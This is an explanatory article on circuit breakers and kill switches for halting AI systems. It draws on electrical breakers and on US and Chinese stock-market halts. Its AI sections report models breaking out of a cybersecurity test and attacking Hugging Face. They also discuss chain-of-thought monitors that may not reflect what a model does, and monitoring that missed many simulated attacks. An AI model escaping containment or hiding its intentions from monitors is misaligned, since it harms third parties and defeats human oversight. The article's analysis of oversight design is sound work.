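# Circuit breakers for AI: simple mechanisms for halting a dangerous process

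## What a circuit breaker is and what it must do

A circuit breaker is a device or rule that interrupts a process at a preset condition and allows a later restart. The name comes from electrical engineering, where the device keeps wiring from carrying more current than it safely can. Stock exchanges borrowed the term for rules that suspend trading after a steep fall in prices. Emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors and chemical plants work on much the same principle. In 2026, legislators, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and outside researchers began seriously debating how to halt an AI system that had become dangerous, and who or what should halt it.

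### The household breaker

The breaker in a household electrical panel is a switch with two metal contacts. When the contacts touch, the breaker is closed and current flows. When they separate, the breaker is open and the current stops. (Ordinary speech runs the other way: an open tap lets water through.)

In the type common in European homes, two mechanisms can open the switch. One is a bimetal strip, made of two metals that expand at different rates when heated. A current somewhat above the limit heats the strip, which gradually bends until it separates the contacts. The other is an electromagnet. A short circuit sends many times the normal current through its coil, and the magnet's pull releases the contacts with no deliberate delay. The excess current itself supplies the heat or the pull that opens the switch, so no computer is involved and nobody has to judge whether the current is dangerous.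 Most models trip even while someone holds the lever in the "on" position. Afterwards a person can push the lever back, whereas a fuse melts and needs replacing.

Current can keep flowing after the contacts separate by jumping the gap as an arc, a bridge of hot conducting gas. The breaker has to stretch and cool the arc until it goes out, typically 30 to 150 milliseconds after the mechanism trips. A typical household breaker can interrupt about 10,000 amperes; above that, the arc may persist and destroy the breaker and the equipment around it. So a breaker can detect a fault correctly and open on time but still fail because the current is too large to interrupt.

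### Five parts of a halt

The household breaker has five parts that every other circuit breaker shares, whether it halts a stock market or a training run. The *trigger* is the measured condition, or the missing confirmation, that sets off a halt. In a household breaker, it is the heat in the strip or the pull of the magnet. The *decider* is the mechanism or person that turns the trigger into a halt.

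A circuit breaker must also cut the right thing, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. If an electrician fits separate breakers to the live and neutral wires and only the neutral one opens, the appliances stop working but the wires stay live, so the house looks safe when it isn't.

The *default state* is what the process does when the halting equipment fails. Large industrial breakers usually rely on a separate sensing relay with its own power source, often a battery. If that battery is flat, the breaker stays closed and the current keeps flowing. Engineers can instead use a powered magnet to hold the contacts together, so that any loss of power lets them spring apart. That design is fail-safe, but it also stops the current whenever the magnet's power supply is briefly interrupted.

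The last element is the *restart rule*, the condition under which a halted process may resume. A household breaker leaves this decision to whoever is at the panel, even if they haven't found the fault. A worn or overstressed breaker can clear a fault and then explode when someone resets it.

### Breakers, kill switches, dead-man's switches and moratoria

A circuit breaker automatically stops a process when a preset condition occurs. A kill switch stops a system on someone's command and need not act by itself. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the factory version as "one big switch" that shuts off all the machines. Writers on AI often use "kill switch" for both. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), for example, applies the term to safety systems that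 halt refineries and chemical plants when hazardous conditions appear. The distinction still matters because a person takes time to give a command, can be wrong and can decline to give it.

In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, no coherent legal framework governed when officials should use such a power. Of the five parts, the decider was clear, the trigger was a matter of official judgement, and the halt affected far more people than the order named.

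A dead-man's switch stops the process unless a person keeps acting to let it run. Nitzberg suggests building one into every data-centre chip, so that the chip operates only if it receives a message from the authorities each minute. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, proposes breakers that would cut power to data centres and internet hubs worldwide once a week unless human operators acted to keep it on. This arrangement is valuable because the process stops by default, so nobody has to notice the danger and raise an alarm. But a person who has been fooled, or who confirms out of habit, will still keep the process running.

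A moratorium halts a whole activity for a fixed period or until some condition holds, usually before any particular run or system has tripped an alarm. OpenAI imposed one on itself in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The Stack quotes the company as saying that smaller runs first had to "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models do what their makers intend. This restart rule sets no numerical threshold, and OpenAI, which wants to restart, also decides whether the rule has been met.

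Real arrangements mix these types. Fortune (2026) reported that under the procedure OpenAI adopted after the incident, automated monitors alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. People still decide, but the default is now to halt. According to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), the company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove people from the decision and make the procedure a true circuit breaker.

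### The case for low technology

A household breaker is attractive partly because it is so simple that little in it can fail. Maurice Wilkes, who designed EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, made a similar point on BBC radio in June 1951. Some people had proposed wiring two identical computers together so that the calculation would stop whenever their results differed, much as a circuit breaker stops a current. Wilkes opposed this because EDSAC already contained 3,000 valves, and he thought more equipment would mean more breakdowns (Jones 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*).

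Simple hardware is also easy to inspect. An official can find a switch on a power line, trip it and watch the lights go out, but checking that monitoring software works as its owner describes takes experts and a good deal of trust. Rosenfeld, who wants his breakers "dumb, mechanical" and off the internet, expects them to make whistleblowing easier too. A remote attacker, human or AI, also has no way to connect to a switch that is off the network.

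Most importantly, a circuit breaker must be independent of the system it is meant to stop. A halt that relies on an AI obeying a shutdown instruction will fail when the AI has stopped following instructions. The trigger can have a similar weakness. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes on its way to an answer, but Fortune points to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that these notes do not always reflect what the model is actually doing. OpenAI says it designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions there. Even if that works, the trigger still depends partly on the model's notes being accurate, whereas the bimetal strip in an electrical breaker doesn't rely on any such report.

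Simple technology helps much more with stopping a process than with detecting when to stop it. A household breaker works because it directly measures the danger, which is too much current. Nobody has found an equivalent measurement for AI. A data centre may draw about the same power whether its models are summarising contracts or breaking into a stranger's server, so a simple power meter would not detect the difference. A mechanical switch for AI therefore needs either a more complex and more fragile trigger or no sensor at all, as in a dead-man's switch.

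### How much a delay costs

The response delay of a halt is the time from when the danger starts to when the halt takes effect. In that time, people or automated systems have to detect the danger, decide to stop the process, and carry out the stop. The delay matters more the faster the process is growing.

If a process doubles in size every T hours and a halt takes effect after a delay of D hours, the process doubles D/T times during the delay, growing by a factor of 2^(D/T). With a doubling time of one hour and a delay of six hours, it doubles six times and is 64 times its original size when it stops.

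Halving the delay takes the square root of the growth factor. For a slow process this hardly matters, since the square root of a number close to 1 is also close to 1. For a fast one it changes everything:

| Doubling time | Growth with a 6-hour delay | Growth with a 3-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.006 times | 1.003 times |
| 1 day | 1.19 times | 1.09 times |
| 6 hours | 2 times | 1.4 times |
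| 1 hour | 64 times | 8 times |
| 10 minutes | 69 billion times | 262,000 times |

A designer can also use the formula to find the longest tolerable delay, which is T × log₂ G if people can cope with growth by a factor of G. For tenfold growth, that is about 3.3 doubling times, which is a little over three hours if the process doubles hourly and 33 minutes if it doubles every ten minutes. OpenAI's procedure can take a full hour from detection to pause. In that hour, a process that doubles hourly grows twofold, and one that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold. Any time before detection adds to the delay.

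A dead-man's switch has a built-in delay, because a danger that begins just after one confirmation can continue until the next is due. The delay is negligible for most processes with Nitzberg's one-minute signal. But Rosenfeld's signal is weekly, so a process that doubles daily could grow 128-fold before the power went off, even if every operator had noticed the danger and refused to confirm.

The formula 2^(D/T) assumes a constant doubling time, which is rare in practice. It overstates the damage if growth slows because the process runs out of room or fuel. It understates the damage if the doubling time shrinks. That is the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some dangers do not grow. If an AI agent is stealing a file, a halt prevents the harm only if it comes before the copy is complete.

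### Missed dangers and false trips

A more sensitive circuit breaker trips sooner, but it also halts the process more often when there is no danger, which is called a false trip. A breaker insensitive enough never to trip falsely will miss some real dangers. For any given sensor, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

A breaker's threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let M be the harm from missing a real danger, F the harm from a false trip, and p the probability that an alarm is real. Halting is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a false trip, halting is the better choice whenever the chance of real danger is above one per cent. Much of the disagreement over AI breakers is about the size of M. Someone who thinks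 the worst case is human extinction will want to halt on almost any alarm, unlike someone who expects a few hacked websites.

When dangerous runs are rare, even an accurate trigger can trip mostly on harmless ones. Suppose one training run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a trigger catches every dangerous run but also trips on one per cent of the harmless ones. It will produce about a hundred false trips for each real one, and staff who have restarted safely a hundred times are likely to restart the next time too. Current AI monitors also miss many attacks. Scribner reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks built for the test. The monitoring never detected 20 of the attacks and detected only eight in all ten trials.

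Electrical engineers ease the trade-off by making the response depend on the size of the fault. The bimetal strip lets a small overload run for a while, since many small overloads pass harmlessly, and the magnet trips the breaker at once on a large one. Engineers also match the breaker to the load. A 10-ampere type B breaker trips instantly at a threshold between 30 and 50 amperes. For a type K breaker of the same rating, designed for equipment that draws brief surges in normal use, the threshold is between 80 and 150 amperes.

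A circuit breaker can also limit the harm from false trips by cutting off less. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre, because broader cuts cause more collateral damage. Scribner reports that the software company MuleSoft sells a product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. A breaker that makes a narrow cut can trip at slight signs of danger because a mistake does little harm, but one that blacks out a region needs much better evidence, and gathering it lengthens the response delay.

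Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned to use" it, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and hurts its competitive position. A company bears most of the losses from its own false trips, while much of the harm from a danger it misses may fall on other people. A company left to itself therefore has reason to set its threshold too high.

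### From Turing's remark to the politics of 2026

The idea of cutting the power to a thinking machine goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing said that a machine that could think might think better than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing mentioned the switch only in passing, while making a point about human pride. He did not propose it as a safety device or ask whether it would work. He was describing a kill switch rather than a circuit breaker, since somebody would have to recognise the strategic moments.

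That question became a political one in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Observers quoted by Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called it the first real-world case of loss of control. Members of Congress from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which a Washington Examiner commentary, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), criticized as dangerous in itself. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were competing to build the strongest models, both called for development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic co-founder had told the BBC that kill switches might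 have to be mandatory. That same week, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected such calls. By the end of the month OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models and then held back a new one over its own researchers' safety concerns, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. In polling cited by Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

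## Trading halts in the United States since 1987

Proposals for halting AI have almost no track record. American stock exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988. After the important halts, regulators or the exchanges reconstructed the day's events, in one case to the second. Computer programs place many of the orders, faster than a person could follow, so the exchanges have already run into several of the problems an AI circuit breaker would face.

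### The crash of 1987 and the argument for planned halts

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 per cent. President Reagan gave a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady 60 days to explain the fall. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the start of the slide to ordinary bad news about a large trade deficit and a tax proposal that made takeovers less attractive, but the news did not explain the speed. Some big investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall. Their selling pushed prices down, which required them to sell more. Other traders expected this and sold first. Three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares that Monday, plus futures equivalent to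 $2.8 billion of shares.

A stock index future is a contract whose value follows an index of shares. Traders called arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. After midday on 19 October they could no longer do so, because the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system had clogged. This slowed the selling programs, which may have looked helpful to the exchange, but it also removed the arbitrageurs who would have bought futures. Futures fell well below the shares they tracked, and the gap pushed share prices down further. The Task Force concluded that shares, futures and options were one market and that halting one part alone could make things worse in the others, so any circuit breaker would have to stop all of them together.

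The report gave several reasons for halting trading. One was to find out who could still pay. A professional trader could buy a futures contract worth $130,000 with a deposit of $7,500, about 5.8 per cent of its value, so a price fall of that size wiped out the deposit. When a position loses money, the trader faces a margin call, a demand for more cash at short notice. Rumours that clearing houses (the bodies that guarantee trades) and large firms had failed led some dealers to trade less just when the market needed them. A pause gives people time to settle up and check such rumours. It also gives the exchange time to find buyers by publishing the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which can attract investors who think the shares have become cheap.

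The Task Force also hoped that circuit breakers would change how investors behaved before a crash. Portfolio insurers had planned to sell large amounts quickly, which assumed more liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) than the market ever had. If everyone knew that trading would stop after a steep fall, fewer people would adopt strategies that depended on selling during one.

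Halts trap people who want to get out of the market. The Task Force replied that trading stops in a violent market anyway. By midday on 20 October, several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating, and trading in many individual shares had stopped too. The Task Force argued that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". That argument is persuasive for a market close to seizing up, but it doesn't justify a breaker that trips well before that point, which is what happened in the first real trip.

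### A threshold that aged

The first circuit-breaker rules took effect in October 1988. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were declines of 12 and 19 per cent at the time. The government working group that proposed these thresholds expected quarterly reviews to keep them near those percentages. According to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff study from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, the thresholds were not changed as the Dow rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was a decline of only 4.5 per cent, less than half the original percentage.

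Exchanges halved the length of the halts in 1996 and raised the thresholds early in 1997, though not by enough. The later changes appear in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms:

| Rules approved | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
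| October 1988 | 250 points (12%), 1 hour | 400 points (19%), 2 hours | none |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 400 points (7%), 1 hour | none |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), 1 hour | none |
| April 1998 | 10%, 1 hour | 20%, 2 hours | 30%, rest of the day |
| May 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

An AI threshold set in fixed units, such as a number of computing operations, could become outdated in the same way if ordinary systems kept growing past it.

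The market-wide breaker tripped on only one day before 2020, as the stock exchange IEX notes in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*. On 27 October 1997, with Asian markets in turmoil, the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point loss that would halt trading at 1:59 p.m., recovered about 70 points, and then fell past the limit at 2:36. Trading stopped for half an hour, and 24 minutes after it resumed the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a second halt. That halt was meant to last an hour, but the trading day had only half an hour left, so the market stayed closed until morning. The next day prices fell a little further and then rallied, and the Dow closed up 4.7 per cent.

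The SEC staff interviewed traders at the busiest firms, and all of them said the first halt came too early. The Dow had fallen only 4.54 per cent, which had happened on 11 other days since 1945. No firm had a cash problem, and few needed the time to check their systems. Most shares had no large imbalance of orders to advertise to buyers. Investors with standing orders mostly left them alone or withdrew them. Traders at most firms simply waited. The staff called the halt benign but of little use, which seems fair, since none of the jobs the Task Force had imagined for a halt needed doing.

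The second halt probably did some harm. Between 3:06 and 3:30, shares in the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies, fell about 0.10 per cent a minute, ten times the morning's rate. Nearly every firm blamed the magnet effect, in which announcing a halt threshold speeds up movement towards it, but the staff declined to conclude this from a single event. The restart rule gave people a reason to hurry, because anyone still holding a position at the second halt would have to keep it overnight. One firm lost more than $1 million on an options position it could not close in time. Traders told the staff that losses could have been severe on a day when many options expired.

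In April 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds based on falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow, and recalculated the equivalent points each quarter. They also ruled out any halt at the 10 per cent level after 2:30 p.m. to protect the normal close.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an episode now known as the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on it that September. According to the report's executive summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) on the blog Can Turtles Fly, the main indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes.

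*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account of what happened next. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, electronically traded futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. This rule is sensible if heavy volume means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, passing contracts to one another. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. High-frequency traders traded some 27,000 contracts in the seconds before the halt, according to the trade magazine FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

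By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a given level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computer stops matching trades before executing such a chain if doing so would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, people and programs can still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

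Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

The market-wide breaker never tripped. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9 per cent below the previous close, just short of the 10 per cent needed to trigger the breaker's first level. A slightly deeper fall would not have halted trading either, because the first level did not apply after 2:30, during the last 90 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges had written that rule to fix what went wrong in 1997.

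The five-second pause may have caused the recovery. It came exactly at the E-mini's low for the day, according to the IFM (2011). But Stop Logic trips when the price is falling fast and buy orders have nearly run out, which is also when a rebound is most likely, so the timing alone doesn't show that the pause caused it. FOW's report that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market, is stronger evidence, because it means the recovery began with a change among the buyers and not with the end of the fund's selling.

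Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account trading the E-mini, found that high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. These traders passed contracts around quickly but would not keep them. This suggests that only investors willing to hold for longer could absorb the sale, and they were slower to arrive. Few people can assess a collapsing market in five seconds, so the auction and the trading programs probably mattered more than human reflection. The joint report, in a passage quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), mentions traders reassessing their strategies and algorithms resetting their parameters. A joint advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another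 Flash Crash*, but its members warned that five seconds might be too short if big news had caused the fall.

The pause covered only the E-mini futures contract. Individual shares had no such protection, and while the E-mini recovered, buyers were disappearing from parts of the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 different securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny. Market makers, the dealers who must always quote a price, had met that duty with "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that they never expected anyone to accept them. When all the better bids were gone, sell orders were filled at these prices.

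### A band around every share

Regulators responded first with a circuit breaker for single shares. From June 2010, if a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange paused trading in it for five minutes. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which is supposed to prevent bad trades rather than react to them. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band was initially 5 per cent either way for the most heavily traded shares and 10 per cent for most others, with wider limits near the open and close. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band, and if trading does not return inside it within 15 seconds, they pause the share for five minutes.

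The SEC approved the current market-wide thresholds on the same day. The exchanges replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 and began recalculating the thresholds daily. They lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent and shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day and can now start as late as 3:25 p.m. The 20 per cent halt can start at any time.

The single-share bands were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. The market-wide breaker did not trip, but the bands halted trading 1,278 times, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner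 cited an estimate of about 85 per cent.

A badly chosen reference price caused part of the trouble. There is no five-minute average at the opening, so if a share opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the best buy offer and the best sell offer. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but frightened dealers offer to buy at $20 and sell at $50. The midpoint is $35, and a 20 per cent band around it runs from $28 to $42. The exchange therefore blocks every trade near the fund's true value, and trading in the fund soon halts. A paper in the SEC's file on the price bands reports that most trading halts occurred in securities with no opening trade, and that the exchanges thought the midpoint often gave a skewed starting price. The exchanges changed the method in July 2016.

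One halt may also have led to another. Dealers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other, and they cannot do that safely when trading in either keeps halting. Some funds did trade at sharp discounts to their holdings that morning. As in 1987, but on a smaller scale, trading in linked assets halted separately. The SEC's study of the day did not blame the rules. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) describes the study's conclusions as purely factual, with no policy recommendations.

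### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

All the exchange breakers monitor prices, so they would not be triggered by a single malfunctioning firm if its orders were spread widely enough, as happened on 1 August 2012.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had left an old, unused function in the software that routed its orders to exchanges, and in late July it installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders set off the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. According to the SEC, in 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 from customers, and Knight traded 397 million shares. The SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, says Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion of bets against another 74. Getting out of these positions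 cost Knight more than $460 million.

Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool had no link to the order system, so orders did not stop when the firm passed its own capital limits. In effect, a person had to stop them, and the router kept trading while Knight's engineers looked for the fault.

A crude cut-off would have prevented most of the loss. If its positions grew at a steady rate, Knight was adding almost $150 million a minute. A $500 million limit would then have stopped the router in under four minutes, at about 8 per cent of the eventual exposure. A breaker has the large advantage of working before anyone understands the bug, and the same advantage applies when a company's AI agent starts doing something its engineers can't explain.

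The SEC had already required such a cut-off in 2010, when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be errors or duplicates. Knight became the first firm to face enforcement under the rule and paid $12 million, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule let the SEC punish Knight after the failure, but it had not made anyone check beforehand that the monitor could stop an order.

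### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker tripped four times in eight trading days as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges' Working Group timed each halt and recorded how far the S&P 500 fell from the previous close:

| Date | Halt began (a.m. unless marked) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
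| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the market had been open for one second, and most of the index's shares had not finished their opening auctions.

A computer system receives the value of the S&P 500 every second and compares it with the previous close. When the index has fallen 7 per cent, the system sends a message, and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options. This worked on all four days, but the futures exchange in Chicago did not receive the automatic message. Its staff listened to a conference call and halted trading by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes, and the exchange let the trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come in after the halts.

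The exchanges had prepared as much for restarting trading as for stopping it. Their data systems run four practice halts a year. In 2019, while preparing the first test of reopening on the morning after a 20 per cent fall, the exchanges discovered that their plans for reopening differed. They also found that one data system would have rejected closing prices that the main exchanges sent during such a halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020. After the real halts, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart. The futures exchange has since agreed to reopen its contracts five minutes before the shares, so that investors have some idea of prices before the stock market reopens.

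Prices went lower after all four halts, but this does not count as failure, because regulators said when they approved the first breakers in 1988 that the aim was not to keep the market from reaching new price levels. The Working Group instead looked at how disorderly trading was. Quoted prices were more volatile on the halt days than on other days that spring, but after each reopening their volatility fell to about that of the other turbulent days. Opening and reopening auctions together handled roughly as many shares as an ordinary opening auction in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, and it saw no sign of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. The World Federation of Exchanges, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reported a similar result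 from detailed trading data on the same four halts. Both bodies represent exchanges, which write the rules for the halts and carry them out, so neither is neutral.

One of the Working Group's measurements is harder to reconcile with its conclusion. In the five minutes before the halt on 18 March, the number of shares on offer at the best available prices was close to its January level for most kinds of security. By that measure, the market was not running out of buyers. The 7 per cent trigger detects a large fall in price, but a market can fall a long way and still work properly, as it did in 1997.

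None of these studies can show what would have happened without the halt. A breaker trips only when trading is extremely volatile, and extreme volatility tends to subside by itself, so a drop in volatility after a halt may not have been caused by the halt. The Working Group compared the halt days with January 2020 and with the rest of that spring, but those days had no halts because they were calmer to begin with. News may also have affected trading. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero the day before the third halt and announced emergency lending the day after it. The closest comparison is 11 March, when the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 per cent and then turned upward without a halt. But that is only one day, and the breaker still influenced trading that afternoon because traders knew that a 7 per cent fall would trigger a halt.

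A proper experiment would have to vary the thresholds at random. Exchanges could perhaps give similar shares different price bands and compare them over a few years. But there is only one market-wide breaker, and it had tripped on five days by the time of the Working Group's report in 2021.

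## China's four-day circuit breaker of January 2016

China's stock exchanges had a market-wide circuit breaker for four trading days in January 2016. It closed the market early on two of those days, and the regulator then withdrew it. Many people blamed the fall in prices on the magnet effect, which American traders had also suspected after the second halt of October 1997. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the breaker caused.

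### The rule and its two trips

Chinese shares soared in early 2015 and then crashed. The CSI 300, an index of large companies that trade in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 per cent between June and August, according to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) consulted the public on a circuit breaker for two weeks in September and announced the final rule on 4 December. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index rose or fell 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 per cent, the market closed for the day.

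GlobalCapital's *China can circuit-break its way back to order* called these thresholds sensible because Chinese shares had seldom swung by more than 5 per cent in the previous decade. But in 2015, the year of the crash, the CSI 300 moved by more than 5 per cent on 33 separate occasions.

The first trading day under the rule was Monday 4 January. The times below come from Jian and colleagues and from three notices by HKEX, the company that runs Hong Kong's exchange, including its *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016).

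| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Fall reaches 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Fall reaches 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Normal closing time | 3:00 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. |

Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that sell orders piled up at one of China's largest brokers during Monday's 15-minute halt, as investors tried to sell before a 7 per cent fall closed the market. When trading resumed, volume rose to its highest of the day. On Thursday the market opened about 3 per cent down and reached the first threshold in 12 minutes. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) gives that day's total trading time as 14 minutes, the shortest on record in China. By then Shanghai shares had lost 12 per cent since 31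 December and Shenzhen shares 15 per cent, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

### A gap of two percentage points

In the United States, the market closes for the day if it falls 13 percentage points beyond the level that triggers the first halt. In China the gap was only 2 points, so once prices were down 5 per cent and the first halt had been triggered, a further fall of 2.1 per cent from that level closed the market for the day.

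How long a market takes to cross such a gap depends on its volatility. If the price moves up or down at random each minute, the moves partly cancel out, so the distance it typically covers grows only with the square root of the time. The time needed therefore grows with the square of the distance, and a gap three times as wide takes about nine times as long to cross. If each move is twice as large, the crossing takes a quarter as long.

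In the data that Jian and colleagues collected, a typical one-minute move in CSI 300 futures (one standard deviation) was 0.18 per cent while the rule was in force. As a rough estimate, a price moving at random with that volatility would need a little over two hours to cover 2.1 per cent. If volatility tripled, which is plausible in the middle of a crash, it would need about 15 minutes. The actual market took about six minutes on Monday and about one on Thursday. The narrow gap made a short interval likely, but it doesn't explain one that short. Orders that built up during the halt must have added some of the extra speed, and people hurrying to trade before the closure may have added some too.

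### Why a threshold might attract selling

Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the standard theory of the magnet effect in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Jian and colleagues describe the model as having two trading periods and some traders who need to trade for reasons unrelated to the price. Without a breaker, these traders spread their orders over both periods, because large orders move the price against them. If there is a breaker and the price is close to the limit, the second period may never open, so they move orders to the first. The extra orders move the price further, which makes a halt more likely.

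Suppose a trader has to sell 10,000 shares today, at about 40 yuan each, to pay a bill tomorrow morning. Selling them all at once pushes the price down and costs the trader 4,000 yuan. Selling half now and half in an hour costs 1,000 yuan each time, or 2,000 in total. But if the market closes before the second sale, the trader is left with 5,000 shares and an urgent need to borrow, which costs 9,000 yuan on average. If q is the chance of a closure within the hour, the expected cost of waiting with half the shares is

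1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 9,000 = 2,000 + 8,000q.

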